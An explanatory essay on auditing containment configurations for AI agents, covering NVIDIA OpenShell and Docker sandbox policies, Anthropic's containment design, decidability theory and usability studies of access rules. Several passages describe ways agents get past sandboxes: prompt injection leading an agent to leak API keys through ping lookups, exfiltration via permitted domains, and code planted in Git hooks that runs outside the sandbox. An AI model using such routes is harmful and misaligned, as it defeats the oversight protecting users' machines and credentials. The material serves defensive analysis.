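# Can people inspect and check the configurations that contain AI agents?

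## What a containment configuration is and how it takes effect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands, installing packages or calling web services, and other software carries them out. People who deploy agents usually limit these actions through a containment configuration, the settings that determine what the agent can read, write, run and connect to. Some developers keep these settings in a separate file of declarative rules, which state what the agent may do and rely on other software for enforcement. Others use embedded rules, which are checks in the application's own code.

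The separate file appeals to anyone who has to audit an agent, and NVIDIA uses it to advertise OpenShell, its open-source agent runtime, to compliance departments. In *Which open-source agent runtime lets me define security policies that compliance teams…* (2026), NVIDIA promises that one text file holds every permission, with no hidden defaults outside it. Technical documentation from NVIDIA and its competitor Docker describes something more complicated. How well people can read such a file, or programs can check it, depends partly on what happens between the file and the agent.

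### Sandboxes and the places where rules take hold

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which an agent's code runs with limited access to anything outside it. Egress is the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. An allowlist is a list of permitted destinations or actions. Under default deny, the system refuses everything that no rule permits, so a forgotten allow rule stops the agent from working but exposes nothing. The enforcement point is the component that allows or blocks an action. It may be a filter in the operating system's kernel, a proxy that all traffic must pass through, or a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Some enforcement points apply the rules directly, while others pass each request to a policy engine, a program that checks it against the rules and returns allow or deny.

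*How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes three ways of arranging these parts. The chat service claude.ai runs the model's code in a container on Anthropic's servers and discards the files when the session ends. A layer called gVisor separates the container from the server's kernel, and the code cannot access the user's own files.

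Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's machine. It originally asked for approval before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests, and Anthropic found that they paid less attention to each request as the number grew. Anthropic then added a sandbox built from operating system facilities (Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux). The sandbox lets the agent read files freely, limits writing to the workspace and blocks network access by default.

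Claude Cowork serves office workers, and Anthropic does not expect them to be able to judge a shell command. It runs code in a virtual machine with its own kernel. The only host folders visible inside the virtual machine are the workspace the user selects and a settings folder. Credentials stay in the host's keychain.

A rule such as "write only in the workspace" has no single technical meaning. In Claude Code, the operating system checks each write on a machine full of other files. Cowork uses a virtual machine that doesn't contain most of those other files. Claude Code also has a privileged process outside the sandbox that determines whether the sandbox applies to each command, and Anthropic concedes that a persuasive injected prompt or a tired user can get that process to run a command unconfined. The first version of Cowork had no component that could make that determination. Anthropic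 later moved the agent's main loop out of the virtual machine because a failed startup had made the whole product unusable, but kept code execution inside.

### A small configuration in two forms

Suppose an agent may write only in its workspace, may reach only a package mirror (an internal copy of a public software library) and the model's API, and must see no credentials belonging to the host machine. OpenShell policies use YAML, a plain-text notation of indented names and values. An author might write:

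```yaml
version: 1

filesystem_policy:
  include_workdir: true            # workspace: read and write
  read_only: [/usr, /lib, /etc]    # system directories

network_policies:
  package_mirror:
    endpoints:
      - host: mirror.example.org
        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        access: read-only
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/uv
  model_api:
    endpoints:
      - host: api.model.example
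        port: 443
        protocol: rest
        enforcement: enforce
        rules:
          - allow: {method: POST, path: /v1/messages}
    binaries:
      - path: /usr/local/bin/agent
```

The filesystem block allows writing to the working directory and reading from three system directories. According to NVIDIA's *Policy Schema Reference*, any path not listed is inaccessible. Each network block specifies which programs may reach which destinations. Here, uv, which installs Python packages, may send read requests to the mirror, and the agent program may post to one address at the model's API.

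No line of the configuration specifically covers the requirement about credentials. The requirement is met because nothing gives the agent access to the directories where credentials are stored, and because OpenShell gives the agent a placeholder for the API key, which the proxy replaces with the real key in outgoing requests. A reviewer has to know both facts beforehand, since neither is in the twenty-three lines.

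As embedded rules, the same requirements might look like this, with each function in a different source file:

```python
def save_file(path, text):
    if not path.startswith("/workspace"):
        raise PermissionError(path)
    with open(path, "w") as f:
        f.write(text)

def fetch(url):
    if urlparse(url).hostname not in ALLOWED_HOSTS:
        raise PermissionError(url)
    return requests.get(url)

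def run_command(command):
    env = {k: v for k, v in os.environ.items()
           if not k.endswith("_KEY")}
    return subprocess.run(command, shell=True,
                          cwd="/workspace", env=env)
```

Each check misses some cases, although it looks reasonable by itself. `save_file` accepts any path that begins with `/workspace`, including `/workspace/../etc/passwd` and anything in `/workspace-old`. `fetch` checks the address it receives but follows redirects without checking them. `run_command` strips environment variables ending in `_KEY` but passes on `GITHUB_TOKEN`. It also makes the checks in the other two functions nearly irrelevant, since a shell command can write files and open connections without calling either function.

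A competent programmer would fix all of these mistakes. But a reviewer must also establish that the program has no other route to a file or a network connection, and theory shows that no method can settle such questions for every program. Someone reading the YAML can skip that search, but they have to rely on OpenShell's code. That code, written by NVIDIA, also compares paths, matches host names and handles credentials, so it can contain the same kinds of mistake. For example, Anthropic warns that software has to resolve symbolic links (file names that point to another location) before it validates a path, or a link inside a permitted folder can lead out of it. Moving the rules to a file puts the program logic in one place, where many users depend on it and a few specialists can examine it for everyone.

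### From the file to the running sandbox

A reviewer may read a policy file that the sandbox does not use, because OpenShell can get its policy from three places. It uses the policy that the user names on the command line when creating the sandbox. If the user names none, an environment variable can supply one, as NVIDIA's *Customize Sandbox Policies* explains. If neither is set, the sandbox gets a default policy from its base image. NVIDIA's *Default Policy Reference* lists Claude Code as working under that default unchanged, so a user who forgets to name a policy may have a working agent under rules they have never read.

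Docker Sandboxes, which runs each agent in a small virtual machine, keeps local network rules in a store that users edit by command. They begin from one of three presets, which Docker's *Policies* sets out: Open permits all outbound traffic, Balanced denies by default but permits common development sites, and Locked Down blocks everything, including the model's API. For the example agent the commands would be:

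```
sbx policy set-default deny-all
sbx policy allow network my-agent mirror.example.org
sbx policy allow network my-agent api.model.example
```

The workspace restriction does not appear here because it depends on which folder the user shares when launching the sandbox. Docker keeps credential values separately on the host, where a proxy adds them to outgoing requests. An auditor therefore has to look in three places to check all three requirements.

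A parser then turns the text into rules, and omitted fields can have effects that a reader may not expect. The `package_mirror` block above has no `enforcement` line. NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* gives the default for that field as `audit`, under which the proxy logs a violation but forwards the request anyway. The parser expands `access: read-only` to three HTTP methods (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS), but the proxy doesn't enforce that limit in this block. If uv posts a file to the mirror, the proxy logs the violation and the file still arrives. This mistake is easy to make, and the full example at the end of NVIDIA's own schema reference has the same omission in its entry for the npm package registry. If `package_mirror` had also omitted `protocol`, the proxy would have applied no request rules at all.

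Asterisks cause similar trouble because their meaning depends on where they appear. In an OpenShell URL path, an asterisk matches any run of characters, including slashes, so `/repos/*/issues` matches deeper addresses than most readers would guess. In a program's path, it matches a single component. In Docker's rules, `*.example.com` matches subdomains but not `example.com` itself.

Validation catches some errors. OpenShell rejects relative paths and paths containing `..`, and it refuses to make the root directory writable, but it does not flag the missing `enforcement` line. Normally the gateway, the service that distributes policies to sandboxes, rejects a bad policy and keeps the earlier one active. If a bad policy reaches a sandbox, OpenShell blocks new egress by default, though an operator can set the gateway's own configuration file to keep the last valid policy instead. A team can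 therefore have a new policy file in its repository while an older policy governs the agent.

OpenShell also merges the author's rules with a set of baseline paths that the sandbox needs to function. One of these, `/tmp`, is writable, so the example agent, which was supposed to write only in its workspace, can write there too. On sandboxes with graphics processors, OpenShell also makes `/proc` writable because CUDA, NVIDIA's computing software, requires it. The kernel exposes information about processes through this directory.

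Network rules can be added the same way. Credentials in OpenShell come from records called providers. Attaching a provider can add entries to the policy, according to NVIDIA's *Providers v2*. The built-in GitHub provider gives `git` and GitHub's command-line tool read access to github.com and read-write access to GitHub's API, although the author's file names only two hosts. An administrator can set a global policy that replaces the author's file for every sandbox. An operator who approves a blocked request during a session adds a rule that lasts as long as the sandbox.

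NVIDIA's command `openshell policy get` shows much of this. It prints the authored rules with `--base` and the effective policy, including provider entries, with `--full`. An auditor needs the `--full` output, which is closer to the single complete file NVIDIA advertises than anything a team is likely to have reviewed in version control.

Docker's *AI governance* lists three sources of rules: the developer's local policy, the organization's policy, and kits, which are packages that set up a particular agent and include the rules it needs. A deny rule overrides an allow rule, but the way the sources combine has changed. In June 2026, according to Docker's *Governance*, an active organization policy replaced local policy entirely. By November, according to Docker's *Organization policies*, it disabled only the local and kit allow rules, and deny rules applied from every source. With an organization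 policy active, a developer's own rule blocking a host would have had no effect in June but would have worked in November, even if nobody had changed the configuration.

The merged rules still have to become instructions for particular enforcement points. OpenShell divides them up as follows:

| Part of the policy | Enforcement point | Changeable while the sandbox runs |
|---|---|---|
| `filesystem_policy` | Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts a process's access to files | No |
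| `process` | The user identity that the agent runs under, alongside a fixed kernel filter on system calls | No |
| `network_policies` | A proxy that consults the OPA policy engine | Yes |

Another field, `landlock`, sets what happens when the kernel cannot apply the file rules. The example omits it and so gets the default, `best_effort`. With that default, the same file gave weaker protection in June 2026 than in November. In its June security guidance, NVIDIA warned that a sandbox would start even on a kernel without Landlock, leaving the agent free to open any file its user account could open. The November version describes a mandatory baseline that needs Linux 6.2 or an equivalent backport, and the sandbox does not start if the baseline fails. `best_effort` now covers only the author's additional rules, some of which OpenShell may still skip with a warning.

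OpenShell accepts a connection if the program that opened it, or any program further up the chain that launched it, is on the list of programs allowed to make it. The line that admits `/usr/local/bin/agent` to the model's API therefore also admits every shell command the agent starts, even though it names only the agent.

OpenShell relies on the platform it runs on to block connections that bypass its proxy. With Docker and Podman it disables the container's networking, and its virtual machines have no network device. On Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many servers, it uses the system's network rules, which take effect only if the cluster has a plugin that enforces them. NVIDIA leaves operators to verify that the rules are enforced, and the policy file looks the same whether or not they are. Docker's file rules let an organization restrict which host folders a sandbox mounts,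 but according to Docker's *Organization filesystem access policies*, they do not apply to individual files inside a mounted folder.

Finally, a component called the supervisor applies the restrictions and launches the agent. The filesystem and process rules lock at that point. If someone later tightens `filesystem_policy`, running sandboxes keep the old rules until someone destroys and recreates them. Network rules reload without a restart, and OpenShell closes connections opened under the earlier version. According to NVIDIA's June 2026 developer guide, the supervisor keeps using the last working configuration if a refresh fails. Detaching a provider removes its network rules from the policy, but processes already running keep the credential placeholders they started with. With Docker, an organization's changes can take up to five minutes to reach developers' machines. Engineers call a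 difference that develops between the configuration file and the running system "drift", and some of it appears to be intentional.

### Four questions for a checker

Someone who checks a containment configuration, by eye or with a tool, may be trying to answer any of four questions, and answering one does not answer the others.

A configuration file may not match what its author intended, as with the missing `enforcement` line. Finding that mismatch requires a specification, which is a statement of the intention separate from the file. Even the example agent's short specification is imprecise. When a developer's machine is running an SSH agent (a program that holds login keys), Docker forwards a connection to it into the sandbox. The keys stay on the host, but code in the sandbox can request signatures made with them. This may break the rule that the AI agent must "see no host credentials",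 depending on what the author meant by "see". A tool that reads only the configuration cannot determine that meaning.

A file may also match its author's intention exactly and still permit something dangerous. After an outsider disclosed an attack that sent files out through a permitted address, Anthropic came to treat an allowlist entry as a grant of every function reachable at that domain. Docker cautions that allowing `github.com` lets in whatever other users have put there. Permission to write "only in the workspace" also allows more than it seems to. If the workspace is a live folder on the developer's machine, the agent can plant code in a build script or a Git hook (a small program that Git runs automatically), and the developer's next ordinary command will run that code outside the sandbox. Git hooks do not appear in the usual display of changes. Whether a set of permissions is safe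 depends on the services and files behind the names, which the configuration does not describe.

To find out whether the running system enforces the rules, a person has to check the system itself. They can try to post a file to the mirror from inside the sandbox, or query the kernel for the restrictions it accepted. Reading the configuration file will not reveal that the kernel is too old, that a Kubernetes cluster lacks the necessary plugin, or that a policy never loaded.

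The enforcing software can also be unsound. A proxy can misread a host name, and a kernel flaw can let a confined process out. A guarantee's trusted base is everything that must be correct for the guarantee to hold but that nobody has proved correct. For the twenty-three lines above, it includes the YAML parser, the merging code, the proxy, the policy engine and Linux. Some of these parts deserve more suspicion than others. Anthropic found that the hypervisor, gVisor and the kernel's system-call filter had been dependable across its products, and that the part that failed was an allowlist proxy it had written itself. Before launching code execution on claude.ai, it had focused its review on the newer components built around gVisor, reasoning that capable attackers had been testing the older ones for years.

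## What theory says can be decided about rules and about programs

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and some of them would run programs they had written themselves. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of these users might be hostile. An AI agent that runs its own code poses much the same problem. Anderson's solution is still the usual starting point for arguments that access decisions belong in one small component outside the application.

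### A monitor small enough to examine

Anderson called the component a reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson drew the list as a matrix. Each row is a subject (a user or program), each column is an object (such as a file), and each cell holds the subject's rights to that object, such as read or write.

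A reference monitor has to resist tampering and run on every access. Anderson also required it to be small enough for "analysis and tests, the completeness of which can be assured". Otherwise, nobody can know whether it works correctly in all cases or whether some access bypasses it. Honeywell's GCOS III operating system failed this requirement. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. An evaluator would therefore have had to count the operating system itself, with its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, as part of the monitor.

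Anderson did not think attacking a system could make up for this. Every team of hired attackers the study's panel knew of had succeeded, but a failed attack would have shown only that one team had found nothing.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, applies the same design to agents. It treats the language model as an operating system treats an unknown program, without assuming that the model will behave well. The monitor can consist of several enforcement points, such as a proxy and a tool gateway, as long as together they check every relevant action. Current sandboxes meet Anderson's size requirement poorly, because the Linux kernel, which enforces OpenShell's file rules, is far larger than GCOS III was.

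Keeping the rules in a separate file still helps limit the size of the enforcing code, which can stay the same while each team writes its own policy. When developers embed the rules in the application, the application is the monitor that enforces them, and it grows with every feature.

### Why no tool can answer for every program

*Cedar* (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024) uses a small to-do application to show the difficulty of embedding access rules in program code. One function has four nested conditions that refuse access unless the user is an administrator or the list's owner, reader or editor. A programmer who omits a single "not" changes who gets access. To confirm that editors can do everything readers can, an auditor has to read the application's code.

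A tool could do some of that reading, but no tool can do it for every program. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, considered properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its text looks. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no general procedure can take any program and determine whether it has the property. This is Rice's theorem. A similar argument covers what a program does to files:

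```python
def task():
    p()                                   # any calculation at all
    open("/etc/passwd", "w").write("")    # outside the workspace
```

Suppose `p` only calculates and never touches a file. Then `task` writes outside the workspace exactly when `p` finishes. A tool that could always determine whether a program writes outside the workspace could therefore determine whether any calculation finishes. No program can do that in every case, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936.

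The theorem still allows many useful tools. Rice noted that special methods will exist for particular functions, and a competent reviewer can see that many short programs are harmless. But a tool that takes any program as input must sometimes give a wrong answer, fail to finish or decline to answer. Designers often make security tools reject any program that the tools cannot show to be harmless, accepting that this will block some harmless programs.

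Questions about the rules in a language can be undecidable even if every rule is certain to finish. Rice showed that the result also holds for primitive recursive functions, which correspond to programs in which the number of rounds of each loop is fixed before the loop starts. Such a program finishes on every input, but it has infinitely many possible inputs, and a question about all of them can still be undecidable.

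### Rules simple enough to compare

A rule language must be limited enough for a tool to analyze all inputs together. Suppose each request to a proxy consists of a program, a method and a host, and a rule can only compare these with fixed values and join the comparisons with "and", "or" and "not". The rules contain no loops. They have no side effects, so evaluating one cannot change the outcome of another.

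Each policy is then a logical formula. Policy A allows something that policy B forbids if some request makes A true and B false. Let B be a company's limit and A a team's proposal:

```
A:  program = uv  and  host = mirror
B:  method = GET  and  (host = mirror or host = docs)

A and not B:  program = uv  and  host = mirror  and  method ≠ GET
```

The last line can be true, for example when uv posts a file to the mirror. If the team adds `method = GET` to A, no request can satisfy "A and not B", so the company knows that the proposal stays within its limit.

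The search always ends, even though there are infinitely many host names. These two policies treat all hosts other than `mirror` and `docs` alike, all methods other than GET alike, and all programs other than uv alike, so a tool needs to examine only 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 kinds of request. Practical languages also need text patterns, numbers and groups of users, so their designers have to choose operations that a solver can handle. Amazon designed its Cedar language this way.

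### What a simple language leaves out

Cutler and colleagues say expressiveness is in tension with speed, safety and ease of analysis. Styra's *Comparing OPA/Rego to AWS Cedar and Google Zanzibar* gives examples of what Cedar cannot express. Styra makes OPA, the policy engine that OpenShell's proxy consults, and OPA's language, Rego, competes with Cedar, but the examples are specific enough to check. A Cedar policy cannot check every container in a Kubernetes deployment and reject any whose image comes from an untrusted source. Policy writers cannot define helper functions in Cedar, so they cannot write a rule about an application called "salary-reporter" if the request contains only network addresses. Cedar can permit or forbid a connection but cannot redirect it.

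Someone who needs one of these features will put it outside the policy. In Cedar, the application supplies the facts that the rules consult, such as who owns a file. A developer could write code that looks up an address and supplies the application's name as one of those facts. The policy would then be easy to analyze, but any proof about it would assume that the lookup was right. An auditor would also have to examine the lookup code and would face the difficulties that Rice's theorem implies.

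For agents, the most important facts may be the hardest to supply. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that the instruction "do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive in a given context, which formal policy languages cannot express. Someone has to label the data first or replace the instruction with something cruder, such as a list of folders.

Teams also add programming features around a simple language. A company with forty similar agents will not want to maintain forty policy files by hand, so an engineer may write a template:

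```
include "base-policy"
for repo in team.repositories:
    allow host_for(repo)
if environment == "staging":
    allow "*.internal.example"
```

The hosts an agent can reach depend on the included file, the team's list of repositories, the function `host_for` and the environment where the template runs, so a reader cannot determine them from these few lines alone. If `host_for` can be any code, Rice's theorem applies to the template just as it does to the application.

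The remedy is to run the template and check the file it produces, which is again a plain list of rules. The check covers only that file, so staging and production need separate checks, and adding a repository to the team's list requires another. OpenShell's YAML has none of these programming features, but a checking tool still has to read the effective policy, which merges in the baseline and provider rules.

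### When actions can change the permissions

So far the permissions have stayed fixed while a tool examined them. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked what happens when users can change them. They started from an access matrix like Anderson's and added commands that alter it. A command checks whether certain rights are present, then carries out a short list of operations. It can enter or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else permission to read it:

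```
command CONFER_READ(owner, friend, file)
    if own in (owner, file)
    then enter read into (friend, file)
```

Commands contain no loops and cannot call one another. An auditor would want to know whether any sequence of commands could put a particular right into a cell that lacked it, which Harrison and colleagues call a leak. They proved that no algorithm can answer this for every set of commands and every starting matrix.

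Their proof uses commands to imitate a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. Each tape cell becomes a subject. The subject's right over itself records the symbol in the cell, and the right `own` links each cell to the next. Another right, named after the machine's current state, marks the cell that the machine is reading. If the tape holds W, X, Y, Z and the machine is reading the second cell in state q, the matrix looks like this:

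| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s1** | W | own | | |
| **s2** | | X, q | own | |
| **s3** | | | Y | own |
| **s4** | | | | Z, end |

Suppose that in state q, reading symbol X, the machine writes Y, switches to state p and moves left. The matching command checks that s1 owns s2 and that s2 holds X and q. It then deletes X and q, and enters Y for s2 and p for s1. When the machine moves past the last cell, a command creates a new subject to extend the tape. The right named after the machine's final state appears in the matrix only if the machine reaches that state, and no algorithm can determine for every machine whether it will. Each command is easy to read, but users can issue any number of them, and the matrix serves as memory.

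Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found two errors elsewhere in the 1976 paper, but the undecidability proof stands. According to Purdue University's lecture slides, *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question remains undecidable even in monotonic systems, where nobody can delete a right or destroy a subject or object.

Forbidding commands that create subjects or objects does make the question decidable, though in the worst case it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In the same year, according to the textbook chapter *Foundational Results*, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed to decide security grows only in proportion to the system's size. Harrison and colleagues stressed that their theorem does not rule out settling individual cases.

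A sandbox that locks its rules at launch, as OpenShell does with file rules, avoids the problem. An auditor can look up whether the agent may write to a folder, and the answer will hold for the session if the enforcement works. Network rules can change during a session, because an operator can add one by approving a blocked request. If the auditor assumes that the operator might approve anything, every host that an approval can unlock is potentially reachable, and the analysis is useless. Harrison and colleagues handled such cases by removing trusted people from the matrix before asking about leaks. The auditor would likewise leave out the operator and check what the agent can obtain alone.

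The theorem matters more for an agent with cloud credentials that let it create accounts and assign roles to them. An auditor has to check the agent's current permissions and also work out which permissions it could give itself or an account it creates.

### How long an answer can take

A tool that is guaranteed to find an answer may still take too long. The comparison of policies A and B involved 12 kinds of request, but each additional independent yes-or-no condition doubles that number. Fifty such conditions give about a quadrillion combinations.

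Boolean satisfiability is the problem of finding values for yes-or-no variables that make a formula true, or establishing that none exist. A policy's author can use any such formula as a condition, so deciding whether a policy allows anything at all is at least as hard as satisfiability, and so is deciding whether one policy allows something another forbids. Satisfiability is NP-complete, which means a proposed solution is quick to check but no known algorithm is fast on every formula. The leak question is also NP-complete when each command performs a single operation, a restriction that Harrison and colleagues considered unrealistic. Their proof wrongly ignored commands that delete rights, and Tripunitara and Li corrected it.

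These results concern the worst case, and the policies that people write are often much easier to analyze. Cutler and colleagues translated and solved questions about the policies for their example applications in an average of 75.1 milliseconds. *The Exponential Time Refutation*, by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, reports that in October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard form of satisfiability needs exponential time. A better theoretical bound on the hardest cases does not by itself make policy tools faster.

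### What a monitor can enforce by watching

Even a precise rule may be impossible to enforce. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that observe a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a rule. Such a monitor has information only about what the program has done so far, not about what it will do later or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite step and in a way that later steps cannot undo.

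For example, a monitor can enforce the rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor only has to track whether the program has read a file and, if it has, stop the program at its next attempt to send.

A monitor that sees only one run, however, can't check a rule that nothing an agent sends may depend on a secret key, because the answer depends on what the agent would have sent with other keys. Suppose the agent reads the key and then posts "build passed". If it would have posted "build failed" with another key, the message reveals something about the key, and the agent has broken the rule. But an agent that read the key and ignored it could have posted the same message, and the monitor would have seen the same run.

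A monitor can prevent such leaks by enforcing a stricter rule, such as the ban on sending after reading. But a coding agent has to read files and then contact its model, so that ban would stop it almost immediately. An allowlist of hosts lets the agent work but doesn't prevent it from sending the key to a permitted host.

A stricter version of an enforceable rule never permits a run that the earlier version prohibited, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* counts among the advantages of explicit policies. A reviewer therefore does not have to recheck the existing prohibitions if a change only removes permissions and the enforcing software stays the same.

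Schneider also warned that a rule about sending works only if its author has identified every way the program can send something, including ways buried deep in the system. Claude Code once required approval for many shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but not for `ping`, which tests whether another machine is reachable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack in which instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read API keys and pass them to `ping` as part of a host name. To find the host, the computer sent the name, including the keys, in a lookup request that reached the attacker's server.

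## How well people read and review access rules

Amazon kept Cedar simple so that a solver could combine all the rules in a policy and work out what they permit. Someone who reviews a policy by eye has to do the same, and can get it wrong even when every rule is easy to read. CERIAS's *Expandable Grids*, a project page from a security research center at Purdue University, gives an example from Windows XP. A user named wesley can write to a file because he belongs to a group, ProjectF, whose members can, but the permissions window for wesley shows only that he can read it. To find out that he can also write to it, a reviewer has to know that he is in the group and then look at a separate list of the group's rules. Many people in the project's studies misread this policy. A reviewer can misread OpenShell's rules in the same way when an attached provider adds hosts that the author's file does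 not name.

### Showing what the rules add up to

*Expandable grids for visualizing and authoring computer security policies* (Reeder, Bauer and colleagues, 2008) presents a grid that replaces the list of rules. Its columns are users and groups, and its rows are files and folders. Each square is green if the rules together allow access and red if they don't. According to Endert's class slides, *Visualization* (2009), 36 engineering undergraduates with no experience as system administrators tested either the grid or the ordinary Windows XP window. In some tasks they only had to work out what a user could do, and in others they had to change permissions, compare groups or resolve conflicting rules.

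Bauer (2009), in *Why Usability Can't Be Just Skin Deep*, reports accuracy on nine kinds of task, each tested with a small and a large policy. Grid users were more accurate in thirteen of the eighteen combinations, Windows users were more accurate in three, and two were ties. The grid showed no advantage on simple changes. On the complex reading tasks, 94% of grid users and 17% of Windows users were right with the small policy, and 100% and 39% with the large one. On complex conflicts, 89% of grid users and no Windows users succeeded with the small policy, and 100% and 6% with the large one. Endert adds that grid users were significantly faster.

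But the grid version also differed from Windows in how it chose between rules when one allowed an access and another denied it. Bauer explains that the grid version let the most recent rule win, which Windows did not, so the researchers couldn't tell how much of the improvement came from the display.

Reeder, Bauer and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of Access-Control Policy Conflict-Resolution Methods on Policy-Authoring Usability*, ran another experiment to separate the effect of the grid from the effect of the method for resolving conflicts between rules. They divided 54 students from technical subjects into three groups of 18. The first group used the ordinary Windows interface. The second used the grid with the Windows method, under which a denial usually wins if the conflicting rules concern different users or groups, but a rule about a file beats a rule about the folder containing it.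 The third used the grid with a new method, under which the more specific rule wins, and a denial wins if neither is more specific overall. The table gives the share of each group that completed each task correctly.

| Task and goal | Grid, new method | Grid, Windows method | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charles: keep his own access after he joins a group that has none | 56% | 6% | 0% |
| Kent: make the group's denial override his own access | 50% | 88% | 78% |
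| Lance: keep him out of every file in a folder | 94% | 39% | 0% |
| Adria: allow access in a conflict like Lance's | 61% | 83% | 39% |
| Jana: give her access despite a group's denial | 89% | 11% | 44% |
| Pablo: the same problem as Jana's | 72% | 22% | 39% |
| All six | 70.4% | 41.7% | 33.3% |

The grid alone raised overall accuracy by 8.4 percentage points, and the new method added another 28.7. In Jana's task, people who had the grid but kept the Windows method did worse than people with no grid. When they clicked a red square, they created a rule allowing Jana access, but the square stayed red because the rule denying her group access still took precedence.

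In all six tasks, people had to change a policy, whereas an auditor mostly reads one. The 2008 reading tasks are closer to an auditor's work. The grid helped a great deal in those tasks, although the different method of resolving rule conflicts may have made some of the policies easier to work out.

The overall scores also don't separate missing permissions from excess ones, a difference that matters for an agent's sandbox. If an agent lacks a permission it needs, it will fail and somebody will notice, but an agent with a permission it should not have may work perfectly for months. Two of the tasks required participants to withhold access. Half of the participants using the new method failed Kent's task. Most of those using the Windows method failed Lance's, because a rule that gave his old group access to one file overrode the rule that kept him out of the folder. Docker's simpler principle,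 that a denial always overrides an allowance, would have kept both men out. It would also have made Jana's task hard, and Reeder and colleagues warn that people who cannot get the policy they want may settle for one that is too permissive.

The test system in that study had about 500 users and groups and 500 files and folders. An agent's policy usually covers one agent and a few programs, so there are fewer rules to combine, but they come from more places. OpenShell's `--full` output collects the rules, which would solve the problem in the wesley example, where a group went unseen. The reader still has to work out what the rules permit together, unless a tool computes that first.

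### Repairing a policy when something stops working

People often change access rules because someone cannot access a file they need. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (2017), by Xu and colleagues, examines how administrators respond. *From Paranoia to Compliance*, by Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, says the study covered 486 real cases, some from online forums. *Multiview*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that the repair introduced a security misconfiguration in 38.1% of cases. Many of these misconfigurations came from trial and error. The administrators had too little information about why the system refused access, so they loosened settings until the request went through.

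Shen and colleagues give an example from the Apache web server. A user named Alice needs to read one year's applications, but only staff can open the folder that holds the applications from every year. An administrator could write a rule for the one subfolder, but it is quicker to add Alice to the staff group, which lets her see everything the staff can see. Either change gives Alice the access she needs. Users report missing access but rarely report excess access, so nobody is likely to ask the administrator to correct the broader change. The example simplifies a real problem from a forum, where the most popular answer was to turn off Apache's access control completely.

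Shen and colleagues built a tool, Multiview, that tries out possible repairs on a copy of the system. It shows the administrator the narrowest repairs it finds and everything else each would newly permit. They tested it with 20 people, 11 of them professionals, on five real problems. With the tool, insecure repairs fell from 44.0% to 2.0%, and diagnosis took 62.0% less time. Participants still had to decide which repair suited the organization, but they could first see the consequences of each. In a separate test, Multiview could diagnose 89 of 112 recorded problems.

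An operator is in much the same position when an agent stops because its sandbox has blocked a connection. Suppose uv cannot download a package because the mirror redirects it to another host. The package would install if the operator let uv read from that host, allowed every subdomain of the company's domain, or gave the agent open internet access for the afternoon.

Some errors never produce a complaint. The example policy is missing its `enforcement` line, but uv still works as usual, so the policy's author has no reason to look again. That author misunderstood what a setting does, which is one of four root causes of misconfiguration that *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) identified from 823 real cases.

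Xu, Pandey and Klemmer (2016), in *An HCI View of Configuration Problems*, attribute these problems partly to plain text files. They argue that such files are designed for people who already understand the system and offer little guidance to anyone else. This is a problem for NVIDIA's promise to compliance departments, because YAML is a plain text format and a compliance officer may never have run a sandbox. In 316 forum posts about securing computer systems, Busch and colleagues found that access control was among the hardest subjects and that people often applied measures to satisfy a regulation without understanding their effect. Forum posts overrepresent people who are stuck, so they cannot show how common the problem is among administrators generally.

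### Reading a precise specification

A formal language can remove ambiguity from a rule, but only for readers who know what its words mean. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studied how people understand linear temporal logic, which engineers use to state how a system must behave over time. It adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. The researchers began the study after two of them attended a talk that introduced the logic with a mistake, which neither the speaker nor the audience noticed.

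They collected questions from a class of 90 students, then tested the most revealing ones on 57 students from the next year's class, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants had to explain some formulas in English, as a reviewer would, and write others from English descriptions, as an author would.

| Group | Wrong when reading a formula | Wrong when writing one |
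|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers chose questions that had caused trouble. The students could check only whether their formulas were grammatical, and a tool that showed example behaviors might have caught some mistakes. Even so, people with experience in formal methods misread about one in seven of the formulas, which were only a line long.

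The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an "always". The ban on sending after reading, which a monitor can enforce, shows how much that matters:

```
always (read implies always (not send))
always (read implies (not send))
```

The upper formula forbids the program from ever sending anything after it has read the file. The lower one, though it looks like the same rule in slightly different words, forbids sending only at the same step as the read, so a program could read a key and send it a moment later.

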